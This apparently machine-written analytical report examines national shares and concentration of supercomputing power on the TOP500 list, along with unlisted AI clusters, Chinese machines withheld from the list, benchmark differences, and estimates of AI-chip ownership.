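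The number of American machines on the list is a poor guide to the American share of its computing power. Between 2013 and 2019 the count fell by more than half, from 264 to 118, but the share fell by only a fifth. During those years the Department of Energy kept buying machines that ranked near the top. Its weapons laboratories have done so since the mid-1990s under a programme that replaced nuclear tests with simulation, and its science laboratories buy machines of the same class. A new top American machine usually arrives before the previous one has fallen far down the list.

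### Japan and the Earth Simulator

Asia had 24.4 percent of the machines on the first TOP500 list, most of them in Japan. Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC built large vector machines, and public laboratories and universities bought them. In June 1996 Japan held the top two places. Hitachi's SR2201 at the University of Tokyo ran at 220 gigaflop/s, and the Numerical Wind Tunnel, built by Fujitsu for the National Aerospace Laboratory, ran at 170. The fastest American machine, at Sandia, ran at 143.

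The Earth Simulator opened a much larger gap. The Japanese government started the project in 1997 to model the climate and the Earth's interior, and shared it among its space, atomic energy and marine science agencies. NEC built the machine, which entered the list in June 2002 at 35.86 teraflop/s (TOP500's worked example gives 35.61). On the November 2002 list, it was 4.6 times as fast as each of the next two machines, both at Los Alamos, which ran at 7.73 teraflop/s.

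The lead lasted five lists, until IBM's Blue Gene/L, an American machine, took first place in November 2004. Japan took and lost first place twice more with machines that Fujitsu built for the research institute RIKEN, and the government paid for both.

| Machine | Programme began | Took first place | Lost first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | 1997 | June 2002 | November 2004 |
| K computer | 2006 | June 2011 | June 2012 |
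| Fugaku | 2014 | June 2020 | June 2022 |

Each programme took five or six years to produce the world's fastest machine, which then held the lead for one to two and a half years. That lead could be very wide at first. In June 2011 the K computer was faster than the next five machines combined.

A single machine can also make a national average misleading. *GPUs* (2012), a paper on computing for scientists, added up the academic and research machines of six countries and divided each total by the country's number of universities in a global top 500. Japan had 814 teraflop/s per university, the United States 300, Germany 191 and the United Kingdom 155. But the K computer alone supplied about three fifths of Japan's total, and the measure assumes that universities share it equally.

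How quickly a country loses a share that rests on one machine follows from the growth of the list. The machine's speed stays fixed while the total grows by a factor *g* each year, so its share halves every

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

years. Until 2008 the average speed on the list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, which gives a half-life of 13 months. Since 2014 the total has grown by a factor of about 1.41 a year, and the half-life is two years. Fugaku fits this well. It had about 6.4 percent of the computing power in the 2023 chart and 2.4 percent of the June 2026 list, and it ran at 442 petaflop/s on both dates.

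Because growth has slowed, a flagship's share now lasts about twice as long, which makes the machine more valuable to the country that owns it. Japan's flagships still arrive nine years apart, long enough for each one's share to shrink to about a twentieth of its initial size. A larger number of ordinary machines keeps Japan's total share from collapsing in between. It had 28 on the list in 2013 and 44 in June 2026, including two large AI systems, ABCI 3.0 at a public research institute and SoftBank's CHIE-4.

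### China's rise and fall, and LineShine

China had 63 machines on the November 2013 list and 19.4 percent of the list's computing power. One machine, Tianhe-2, supplied 70 percent of China's share. The National University of Defense Technology built it with money from the 863 Program, a state plan for high technology. It cost 2.4 billion yuan, or about 390 million dollars, and went to one of the national supercomputing centres, which sell or lend computing time to universities, government departments and companies.

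Over the following six years, China's count rose from 63 to 227. Much of the rise came in jumps. In November 2015 China reached 109 machines, while over the previous half year the United States fell from 231 to 200, Europe from 141 to 108 and Japan from 40 to 36, according to eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*. In June 2016 China passed the United States in both the number of machines and their total speed. Sunway TaihuLight, a new machine in Wuxi, took first place on that list, and China kept first place until June 2018. Including Tianhe-2's earlier time in first place, China led for five years, longer than Japan ever had.

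By November 2019 China had almost twice as many machines on the list as the United States but a smaller share of the computing power, 31.9 percent against 37.8 percent. The average American machine was 2.3 times as fast as the average Chinese one. Most Chinese machines were therefore slow enough to drop off the list after a few years of growth in computing power.

China's share then fell from 31.9 percent in 2019 to about 6 percent in 2023. If China had neither added nor removed machines after 2019, four years of growth in the list's total performance, by a factor of 1.41 a year, would have cut its share to about 8 percent. The actual figure is a little lower, as expected when old machines also drop off the list. The fall therefore fits with China having stopped submitting new machines, and The Next Platform notes that the clusters in China's national laboratories do not appear on the list.

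China's machine count took longer to fall, because a machine stays on the list until enough faster ones arrive. China still had 40 machines in November 2025, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a blog post that an AI agent researched and wrote. It had 30 in June 2026 and 18 in November, when it ranked seventh. Only 27 machines left the list that November, and at least 12 of them were Chinese.

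LineShine debuted during this decline. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as a previously unlisted system, and Meuer and colleagues list its year as 2025 in their June 2026 data. It is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built it from custom Chinese processors, the 304-core LX2. By contrast, 108 of China's 109 listed machines used American processors in November 2015. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, the most of any machine in the top ten, and its 2.198 exaflop/s made up 11.7 percent of the June 2026 list's total performance.

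LineShine also leads on HPCG, a benchmark that uses sparse equations and depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. It reached 22.0 petaflop/s, against 17.4 for El Capitan, so its lead is not just an artefact of Linpack. But its lead on either test is not much evidence about the rest of China's machines. The second fastest, TaihuLight, runs at 93 petaflop/s on Linpack, which was 0.6 percent of the list's total performance in November 2025.

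A single submission, LineShine, raised China's share from perhaps two percent to more than 12 percent. China's share had fallen before, but more slowly. TOP500 (2026) listed no other big Chinese system in its November 2026 edition, and LineShine's share had already slipped to 11.2 percent. At the present rate of growth, LineShine will hold about 5.6 percent of the list in November 2028 unless China submits something else.

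### Europe's pooled machines

European countries have usually had many machines and few large ones. Europe had 26.4 percent of the machines on the first list and 21.6 percent in November 2015. In 2013 the 13 EU countries on the list, including the United Kingdom, had 89 machines and 15.7 percent of the computing power. Johnson pointed out that, counted as one entity, the EU would be close behind China, which had 19.4 percent.

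The EU set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy machines that no member would buy alone. It is funded by the EU and the participating countries, with a budget of about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. EuroHPC and Germany each paid half of the lifetime budget of the JUPITER supercomputer, which is roughly 500 million euros. Ten countries joined EuroHPC in paying for the LUMI supercomputer in Finland.

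The first EuroHPC machine, Vega in Slovenia, started in April 2021. LUMI and Leonardo followed in 2022, MareNostrum 5 in Spain in 2023 and JUPITER in September 2025. In June 2026 every operational EuroHPC machine was on the TOP500. Four of them, JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and the accelerated part of MareNostrum 5, together had 1.80 exaflop/s, or 9.6 percent of the list's total performance. In November 2026, eight years after the programme was founded and about five and a half years after its first machine started, EuroHPC's machines had about 10 percent.

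EuroHPC accounts for only part of Europe's recovery. In 2013, EU countries had 12.1 percent of the list's computing power, excluding the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. In June 2026, just seven machines in EU countries had 16.3 percent. The four large EuroHPC machines contributed 9.6 points of that, Eni's two machines in Italy 5.6, and a cluster that the cloud company Nebius runs in Amsterdam 1.1. The number of European machines on the list also rose, to about 154.

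It's hard to know what Europe would have bought without EuroHPC, since Germany, France, Italy and Spain already had national supercomputing budgets. They might have spent the same money on several mid-ranked machines. The total speed might have been similar, but probably none of the machines would have been as large as JUPITER. That would matter more for jobs that need one large machine than for Europe's share of the list.

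Pooling also makes national figures harder to interpret. Finland had the fourth largest share in the 2023 chart, ahead of Germany and France, because it hosts LUMI, whose 380 petaflop/s made up 97 percent of the Finnish total. Together, the seven EU countries in the chart held 21.6 percent in 2023, more than twice Japan's share and more than three times China's.

No EuroHPC machine has left the list, but their shares are shrinking at the usual rate. LUMI had about 5.5 percent of the computing power in the 2023 chart and 2.0 percent of the June 2026 list. To hold its present share, EuroHPC needs to double its computing power every two years, as the whole list does. The next machine is the French Alice Recoque, which has a planned peak above an exaflop/s. Its builders signed the contract in November 2025.

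### More countries on the list, and more inequality

In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) use TOP500 data to compare 56 countries and conclude that supercomputing capacity is clustering in a handful of them. They also study more than five million scientific papers and find that work combining AI with supercomputing is especially likely to be novel and highly cited. They conclude that unequal access to supercomputers may widen the gaps in science.

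In 2023, the top four countries had 74 percent of both the machines and the computing power. The share of computing power held by the top 5 percent of countries rose from 58 percent in 1993 to 65 percent in 2023. A graph also shows the mean log deviation (MLD) of the number of machines and of their speed from 1995 to 2024.

The 74 percent figure is about right for computing power. In the 2023 chart, the top four countries (the United States, Japan, China and Finland) had 75 percent of the sum for 20 countries. It would be a coincidence if they also had exactly 74 percent of the machines. A bigger problem is that 74 percent isn't a rise, because the top four in November 2013 (the United States, China, Japan and Germany) had 81 percent.

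| Share of computing power | November 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest country | 47% | 54% |
| Top two | 67% | 64% |
| Top three | 76% | 69% |
| Top four | 81% | 75% |
| Effective number of countries | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The leader's share rose while the shares of the countries behind it fell, so the effective number of countries fell. In November 2019, when China's share was close to that of the United States, the effective number was at most 4.1. All three values lie between three and a little over four, so by this measure computing power has been concentrated in a few countries throughout, with no clear trend.

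The comparison for the top 5 percent depends on how many countries are in that group. Five percent of 56 is 2.8, or about three countries. But Johnson found that between 21 and 39 countries appeared on any one list from 1993 to 2013, and 5 percent of those is between one and two. If Bianchini and colleagues took 5 percent of the countries present each year, the group could have grown from one country in 1993 to two later, which alone would have raised its share. If they took three countries in both years, the rise is real. The paper's supplement doesn't specify which method they used.

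The supplement's figure of 56 countries looks like a cumulative count of every country that had ever been on the list. The supplement describes the number of countries as rising sharply until the mid-2010s and then settling at 56. But Johnson's counts of countries on the list fell from a peak of 39 in November 2003 to 28 in November 2013, while the number that had ever been on it rose, reaching 58 by 2013. If 56 is a cumulative count, about half of those countries would have had no machine on the list in any given year.

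That is a problem for the MLD, which is undefined when any country has a share of zero. The supplement gives the formula but no method for handling countries with no machines. Three methods are possible, and they give different results.

One option is to leave out countries that have no machines that year. The MLD then describes only the countries on the list, and it changes when a country joins. In November 2013, 28 countries were on the list. Johnson gives totals for 24 of them, and the MLD among those 24 was 1.81. Four of the 24 (Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Taiwan) had a single small machine each, and without them the MLD would have been 1.53. Including these four raises measured inequality by 0.28 but lowers the American share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

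Another is to replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends largely on the number chosen. If half the countries have no machines, using a gigaflop/s instead of a teraflop/s raises the MLD by half of ln 1,000, or 3.5, which is almost twice the 2013 value. A fixed stand-in also produces a trend, because the mean grows every year and the stand-in doesn't. With the list growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, the MLD would rise by about 0.17 a year even if every country that has machines kept exactly the same share.

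The last option is to use cumulative capacity, adding up each country's machines over all the years. Bianchini and colleagues calculated cumulative totals by country, so they may have done this, and it would explain the 56. Every country that has ever had a machine then has a total above zero. But nine countries, among them Peru, Nigeria and Cyprus, had appeared in only one edition by 2013. Their totals stay fixed unless they return, while the mean grows 41% a year, so each country's term in the MLD rises by ln 1.41, or 0.34, every year. Nine such countries out of 56 raise the MLD by about 0.05 a year, or half a point in a decade, even if the distribution of new machines doesn't change.

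Inequality can therefore rise even as more countries join the list, and with the MLD a newcomer with one small machine itself contributes to the rise. The measure isn't wrong, since a country with one 150 teraflop/s machine is far behind the United States. But the country was further behind when it had none, and because the MLD can't include countries with no machines, its arrival raises measured inequality.

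More countries have machines near the top of the ranking than in 2013, which neither the MLD nor the Herfindahl index shows. In November 2013, five countries had machines at least a tenth as fast as the leader: China, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and Germany. Finland and Italy had joined them by June 2026, and South Korea became the eighth that November with its new machine, HANGANG. A small country can host a leading machine if it spends heavily for its size or if others share the cost. Switzerland had the most computing power per person in 2013, at 963 megaflop/s against 371 in the United States, and Finland got its machine through EuroHPC.

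## What does the TOP500 leave out, and does that change the result?

The November 2026 list omits nearly all the clusters that companies use to train AI, and at least two Chinese machines that probably run faster than an exaflop/s. The 500 machines on the June 2026 list contain about 3 percent of the world's AI chips. The TOP500 therefore can't show who holds most of today's computing power. It is more reliable as a record of change, especially for the years before about 2014, when fewer large machines were missing.

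### The list measured in AI chips

Microsoft's Eagle shows how Linpack speed converts to a number of AI chips, because it uses Nvidia H100s. TOP500 lists its 2,073,600 cores but not its number of chips. The core count includes CPU cores and the streaming multiprocessors of GPUs, which are blocks of arithmetic units. Each of Eagle's servers has two 48-core Intel processors and eight H100s with 132 multiprocessors each, which makes 96 + 1,056 = 1,152 cores. Dividing 2,073,600 by 1,152 gives exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s.

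Eagle reached 561.2 petaflop/s on Linpack, or 39 teraflop/s per H100. At that rate, the June 2026 list's total of 18.74 exaflop/s equals about 480,000 H100s. The world's stock of AI chips has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, so the list amounts to about 3 percent of it. The stock is about 30 times the list, or one and a half orders of magnitude. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes a larger gap, with AI training systems "many orders of magnitude" ahead of traditional supercomputers.

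One machine missing from the TOP500 can have more computing power than much of the list. In March 2025, xAI, an AI company, had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips in its Colossus cluster, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At Eagle's speed per chip, Colossus would reach 7.8 exaflop/s on Linpack, 3.5 times as fast as LineShine. Colossus might be less efficient because it is 14 times Eagle's size, but it would be well ahead of LineShine even at half Eagle's speed per chip.

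### AI companies that don't submit

Companies have little reason to run Linpack on a private AI cluster. The hardware for Colossus cost about 7 billion dollars, or nearly 4 million dollars per day if it lasts five years, and a Linpack run on a very large machine can take most of a day. Publishing the result would also reveal how much computing power the company has. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the benchmark as a distraction for owners of private clusters.

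The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* (2024) estimated that the list was missing perhaps dozens of machines, costing from hundreds of millions to more than a billion dollars, at cloud companies, AI startups and government agencies. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion buys about 29,000 chips with a combined 1.1 exaflop/s, enough for fourth place in June 2026. A $300 million machine would have come 12th.

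Whether adding these machines would make the list more concentrated depends on their sizes. The table shows the effect of adding hypothetical clusters to the November 2026 list, assuming they all run at Eagle's speed per chip.

| Clusters added | Total, exaflop/s | Top ten's share | Effective number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 50% | 27 |
| One the size of Colossus | 27.4 | 63% | 10 |
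| Ten the size of Colossus | 97.5 | 80% | 15 |
| 24 the size of Eagle | 33.0 | 31% | 50 |

Adding a few giant clusters to the list would make the top far more dominant. Two dozen clusters of Eagle's size would instead fill the gap between the five exaflop machines and the rest, reducing the top ten's share by almost 20 percentage points.

The same is true of owners. If five companies shared the 24 smaller clusters equally, the effective number of owners would rise from ten to about 14, because the companies would join the US Department of Energy among the largest owners and the total would be larger. If they shared the ten giant clusters, it would fall to between seven and eight. The Next Platform wrote that "the world is more lopsided than the list makes it look". That is almost certainly right about the gap between the largest and smallest machines, but for owners it depends on how the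 missing clusters are divided.

### Smaller machines that are missing

Leaving out machines that would rank low has a clearer effect. It makes computing power look more concentrated than it is, because those machines would add to the total but not to the leaders' capacity.

If every machine below 124th place on the November 2026 list had an equally fast counterpart that nobody submitted, a list of the fastest 500 machines would total about 20.6 exaflop/s. The top ten's share would be 48 percent instead of 50, and the Gini coefficient would fall from about 0.81 to 0.75. These figures assume that speeds decline smoothly between the 124th and the 500th machine.

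In the most extreme case, unlisted machines as fast as the 124th, at 18.4 petaflop/s, would fill all 376 places below it. The top ten would then have 41 percent of the list's total performance, and the Gini would be about 0.59. This case is somewhat plausible because 18.4 petaflop/s takes only about 470 H100s.

Entering the list takes even less. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked 446th in June 2026 with 3.05 petaflop/s. Judging by its core count, it has just 64 GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. It draws 46 kilowatts. Thousands of companies and universities could probably build a machine as fast, but few of them will ever have thought of running Linpack on it.

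The true 500th machine is probably much faster than the listed one, and the steep drop from the 100th to the 500th machine is partly a result of which machines are submitted. Missing machines affect the top ten's share less than the Gini coefficient, so the share is the better measure for comparing recent lists.

### China's unlisted machines

China's decision to withhold its largest machines has distorted national shares more than any other omission before the AI boom. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China is known to have several exaflop-class machines but no longer takes part in the list. The Next Platform, a news site, estimated Linpack performance at 1.56 exaflop/s for Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou and 1.22 exaflop/s for OceanLight in Wuxi, with theoretical peaks of about 2.05 and 1.5 exaflop/s. No official results exist to check these estimates against.

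If the estimates are right, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight would have been the two fastest machines on the June 2024 list, adding 2.78 exaflop/s to its total of 8.21. China's listed machines had about 6 percent of the list's computing power in 2023. If that share was the same in June 2024, including the two machines would raise China's share to about 30 percent, close to its 31.9 percent in November 2019. The American share would fall from 54 percent to about 40 percent, close to its 2019 level of 37.8 percent.

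On these figures, most of China's apparent collapse after 2019 comes from which systems it chose to submit. The effective number of countries rises from 3.2 to about 3.8, which is within its usual range.

China never stopped submitting altogether. It had 227 machines on the list in 2019, although *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) calls LineShine the first Chinese submission in nine years. Nine years is instead the gap since a machine in China last led the list, which was Sunway TaihuLight in 2017 (TOP500, 2026). In November 2026 the list gained a smaller Chinese machine, CTyun HPC, a cloud platform of the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). It runs on Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators. Hygon chips had last entered the list in 2018.

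The reasons some operators don't submit large machines are mostly inferred. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, attribute the omissions mainly to geopolitical or economic reasons. Outside China, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois also boycotts the list, according to The Next Platform.

China's share today can only be estimated as a range, because it depends on which missing machines are counted, both in China and elsewhere. China's listed machines had at least 11.9 percent of the November 2026 total. Adding Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, if both still run, raises its share to about 23 percent, and also adding the American machine Colossus lowers it to 17 percent.

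### Machines entered to raise a count

Critics think some machines on the TOP500 don't belong there. The Next Platform complained in 2024 that a very large part of the list, mostly in the middle, consisted of machines at service providers and cloud companies that didn't normally run scientific simulations or train AI. In its view, vendors and countries entered these machines to boost their market shares, which pushed many small machines that did real scientific work off the list.

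This makes the list look slightly less concentrated. If the November 2026 list has 100 such machines, each at 6.4 petaflop/s, the average for machines below 124th place, then replacing them with the next 100 machines, each slower than 2.857 petaflop/s, would lower the total by at least 0.36 exaflop/s. The top ten's share would rise by one or two percentage points.

Counts of machines are affected far more than shares of computing power. A hundred machines are 20 percent of the list but, at that speed, 3 percent of its computing power. China's high machine count in November 2019 is therefore less reliable than its share of computing power. The market shares of chipmakers and server companies are also less reliable when measured in numbers of machines, which is how news coverage of each list usually reports them.

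### The cut-off at 500

Most supercomputers leave the list long before their owners switch them off. Benhari and colleagues found that 80 percent of machines stay on it for less than two years and the average stay is 1.4 years. They put a supercomputer's working life at five to seven years. With 500 places on the list, that would mean about 1,800 to 2,500 current and former members were running at any time for most of the list's history. Roughly 1,300 to 2,000 of these would have been former members, though they would have added little to total computing power.

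The cut-off has a bigger effect on comparisons over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* instead includes a machine only if, when it first ran, it had at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer of the time. Applied to the June 2026 TOP500, this rule would keep about 100 machines, since 1 percent of LineShine's speed is 22.0 petaflop/s and the 100th machine ran at 21.85. In 2003, it would have kept all 500, because the leader was only about 90 times as fast as the last machine.

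Shortening the November 2026 list to 100 machines lowers its Gini from about 0.8 to about 0.67. Comparing the Gini of an AI dataset that follows the 1 percent rule with that of the whole TOP500 therefore makes AI clusters look more equal, relative to the TOP500 machines, than they are.

### Why Linpack ranks machines differently from AI work

Linpack differs from AI work mainly in the precision of its arithmetic. HPL-MxP solves the same kind of equations but does the long first step, the factorisation, in low precision. This gives a rough answer. The machine then calculates the error in 64-bit arithmetic, solves for a correction and repeats until the answer is as accurate as Linpack's. The corrections take little work compared with the factorisation, so the result depends mostly on a machine's speed in low precision.

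The ratio of the two scores shows how much of a machine's hardware is specialised for low precision. In June 2026 it was 3.6 for LineShine and 4.5 for Fugaku, neither of which uses accelerators. It was 9.6 for El Capitan and 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4. Dividing each score by the number of chips, which is worked out from the core count as it was for Eagle, makes the difference clearer.

| Machine | Processor | Chips | Linpack, teraflop/s per chip | HPL-MxP, teraflop/s per chip |
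|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | LX2 | 45,360 | 48 | 175 |
| JUPITER | Nvidia GH200 | 23,536 | 42 | 337 |
| CHIE-4 | Nvidia B200 | 4,088 | 33 | 808 |

LineShine's chip is the fastest of the three on Linpack but by far the slowest on HPL-MxP. LineShine has almost twice as many chips as JUPITER and scored 2.2 times as high on Linpack, but the two machines tied on HPL-MxP at 7.92 exaflop/s.

The B200 is a generation newer than the GPU in the GH200. It is 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP and about a fifth slower on Linpack. A company that replaced its GH200s one for one with B200s would drop in the TOP500 while its AI capacity more than doubled.

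Changing the benchmark also changes who leads. The ten best machines on HPL-MxP reached a combined 69.9 exaflop/s. The Department of Energy's three machines had 57 percent of that, compared with 46 percent of the same ten machines' Linpack total. LineShine had 11 percent of the HPL-MxP total, compared with 24 percent on Linpack.

The choice of benchmark matters much less, however, for the list's total compute. Those ten machines were 7.8 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on Linpack, and JUPITER, whose GPUs are from the same generation as the H100, was 7.9 times as fast. The ten machines are therefore equivalent to almost the same number of H100s on either test, which supports the estimate of 480,000 for the whole list. That estimate may be a little high, because machines without accelerators, which are common further down the list, would do worse on HPL-MxP.

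### The reply of the editors and users

The TOP500's editors accept that Linpack resembles few real programs but still defend it. In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues wrote that they had wanted a well-defined test that a machine could run only if its parts worked together, and that engineers could tune for many kinds of hardware. They conceded that Linpack stresses arithmetic first and the network second, and that it is very insensitive to memory speed. They argued that a new benchmark that only swapped the ranks of neighbouring machines would not be worth the trouble, and that a radically different one would raise the same doubts about whom it represents. They expected the choice of benchmark to have very little influence on the main trends, provided that the alternative covered as wide a variety of machines.

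Alternative rankings have also attracted few entries. Graph500, which began in 2010 and measures how fast a machine can search a network of connected points, had fewer than 200 results in July 2015, including one from an iPad. It had 231 in November 2023, according to Benhari and colleagues. That is too few to track the whole field over decades.

The editors' argument about trends holds as long as the ratio between performance on Linpack and on other work stays roughly constant. It did in their comparison of the list with the prize-winning programs from 1993 to 2014. For AI, however, the ratio rose from 7.9 to 24.4 in one generation of Nvidia chips. Linpack still gives a consistent series for 64-bit arithmetic, but it increasingly understates the growth of computing power for AI.

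A different benchmark also wouldn't add the systems that owners never submit. Benhari and colleagues consider the list fairly exhaustive in its early years but less so over the past decade, and note that owners report their own results with almost no independent checks. They still call it the most comprehensive and reliable source on powerful computers over 30 years. The Next Platform criticizes the list but also calls it "an important indicator and dataset".

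*Trends in AI Supercomputers* rejects both the TOP500 and MLPerf, a set of AI benchmarks, as a basis for studying AI because voluntary submissions yield too little data. Its own dataset of 726 machines comes from web searches, company announcements and existing lists, and TOP500 entries with many GPUs were one of its most important sources. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, several times what the TOP500 covers. It favours machines whose owners publicise them, so it underrepresents Google's TPUs, which Google uses internally and rarely discloses the locations of.

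The AI dataset adds up advertised peak speeds, so it is better for estimating how much capacity companies have bought, while the TOP500 is better for judging whether a particular machine works at its full size.

### Which findings survive

The omissions matter least for findings from before about 2014, because few companies then had clusters of AI chips, China was submitting its fastest machines, and the ratio between Linpack and scientific programs was stable. These findings include the list's move away from Zipf's law towards equality by 2003, its later return to a steeper distribution, and the slower growth after 2008. They could still be somewhat off if many small sites had stopped submitting, but that wouldn't affect the speeds of the leading machines.

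The early fall in turnover also holds up, since it was under way by 2014. The latest figures are less reliable. The entry speed in November 2026 equalled about 73 H100s, and owners around the world must have installed clusters of that size without submitting them. The 27 newcomers show that few of the organisations still taking part are buying new machines, but not how fast everyone else is buying.

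The TOP500's No. 1 machine has grown more slowly in the last few years, possibly only because the owner of Colossus never submitted it. The Next Platform calculated in 2025 that, on the old trend, the largest machine would have a peak of about 8 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan, the No. 1 machine at the time, had 2.8. Colossus had almost 12, assuming its chips have the same 59 teraflop/s peak as Eagle's.

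The history of national programmes is more reliable because it is based on the dates and speeds of individual machines, and governments usually want their machines listed. The Earth Simulator's long lead, Japan's nine-year cycle and EuroHPC's growth from nothing don't depend on what anyone else left out, though secret machines could still change the order at the top. The main exception is China's record after 2019, since its government kept the country's largest machines off the list.

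The TOP500's omissions make its present-day levels of concentration unreliable. The top ten's 50 percent, the Department of Energy's 25 percent and any country's share in 2026 are shares of only the machines that owners chose to submit. The list's organisers have noted a shift towards AI "factories" and towards machines that serve many tasks and users at once, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

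## How concentrated are AI chips and clusters today?

Five American companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five largest owners on the November 2026 TOP500 held 56 percent of that list. The gap between AI computing power and the TOP500 is wider for country shares. The United States hosts nearly three quarters of AI computing power, but probably only about 40 percent of the TOP500's.

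The AI figures are estimates, because few owners of AI chips disclose how many they have. Some researchers add up the individual clusters they find, while others estimate how many chips the manufacturers sold and then work out who bought them.

### Clusters found one at a time

The main public count of clusters comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out machines from the articles. They found others on marketplaces that rent out GPUs. They then searched by hand for each machine's chips, owner, location and starting date, according to *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the public version of the data.

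To qualify, a machine had to reach 1 percent of the leader's speed and use chips suited to large-scale AI training, all on one campus. The search found 501 such machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

Companies owned less than 40 percent of the dataset's computing power in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and joint projects made up the rest. Companies own only 26 percent of the computing power of the top 100 machines on the November 2026 TOP500.

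The United States hosted about 75 percent of the dataset's computing power in March 2025, China about 15 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which all did well in earlier supercomputer rankings, had marginal shares. Germany had at least 6 percent of the June 2026 TOP500 and Japan at least 4.4 percent, but a machine that ranks high there can be small by AI standards. Germany's JUPITER, fifth on that list, has 23,536 GPUs, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025.

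The 75 and 15 percent shares are for 16-bit arithmetic, in which the American machines together are 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents, the dataset has 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU. The American total is 7.7 times China's, although the paper's text gives "almost 9". An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, and many chips in the Chinese machines evidently gain less. China's share of the dataset is therefore about 15 percent in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 10 percent in H100-equivalents.

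### What partial coverage does to these shares

Sales figures support the paper's estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Its machines totaled a little over a million H100e in March 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock reached about 12 million by the middle of 2025 and tripled over the full year to about 20 million, which means it started at nearly 7 million. The dataset therefore covered between 9 and 16 percent of the world's stock in March.

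If the missing machines resembled the ones in the dataset, the shares would be right on average but imprecise. For example, Colossus accounts for about a sixth of the dataset's 16-bit speed. If the search had missed it, the American share would have been about 70 percent and the Chinese share about 19 percent. China's share rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 percent by March 2025, and the paper leaves open whether that peak was real.

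The missing machines probably don't resemble the ones in the dataset, which is a worse problem. Suppose group *i* has a share *s_i* of the dataset, and the dataset covers a fraction *c_i* of that group's true capacity. The true share of group *A* is then

$$S_A = \frac{s_A / c_A}{\sum_i s_i / c_i}$$

The 80 percent figure for companies' share is probably too low, because governments publicise their machines more than companies do. If the dataset covers public and joint machines three times as well as company ones, for example, the companies' true share is 240/(240 + 20), or 92 percent.

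It is unclear whether the estimated country shares are too high or too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same kind of data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because little is public about China's computing infrastructure. If the search covered Chinese machines only half as well as the rest, China's true share would be 26 percent and America's 65 percent. Estimates from chip sales and customs records make an error that large unlikely.

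The dataset's coverage is too uneven to compare individual companies. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, very little of Google's and none of Apple's, and it does not rank companies. Calculating the top five companies' share requires data on chip sales.

### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mostly from the manufacturer's revenue and the average price of a chip. It then divides the chips among their buyers. Chips that cloud companies design for themselves are easy to assign, since Google owned all its TPUs through 2025 and Amazon all its Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips, which supply more than 60 percent of all AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, are hard to assign because Nvidia has many customers.

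According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13 percent, Amazon and Google for 9 percent each, and Oracle for 7 to 8 percent. Nvidia told investors that "hyperscalers", companies with very large cloud data centres, accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Nvidia's finance chief said there were five hyperscalers, which Epoch AI takes to be these five companies. To split that half between them, Epoch AI combines financial analysts' estimates with each company's capital spending.

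Analysts put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even as Meta spent heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for that year to 13 percent.

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

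$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

This comes to between 1.03 and 1.06 if *h* is about one half and the discount is 5 to 10 percent. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

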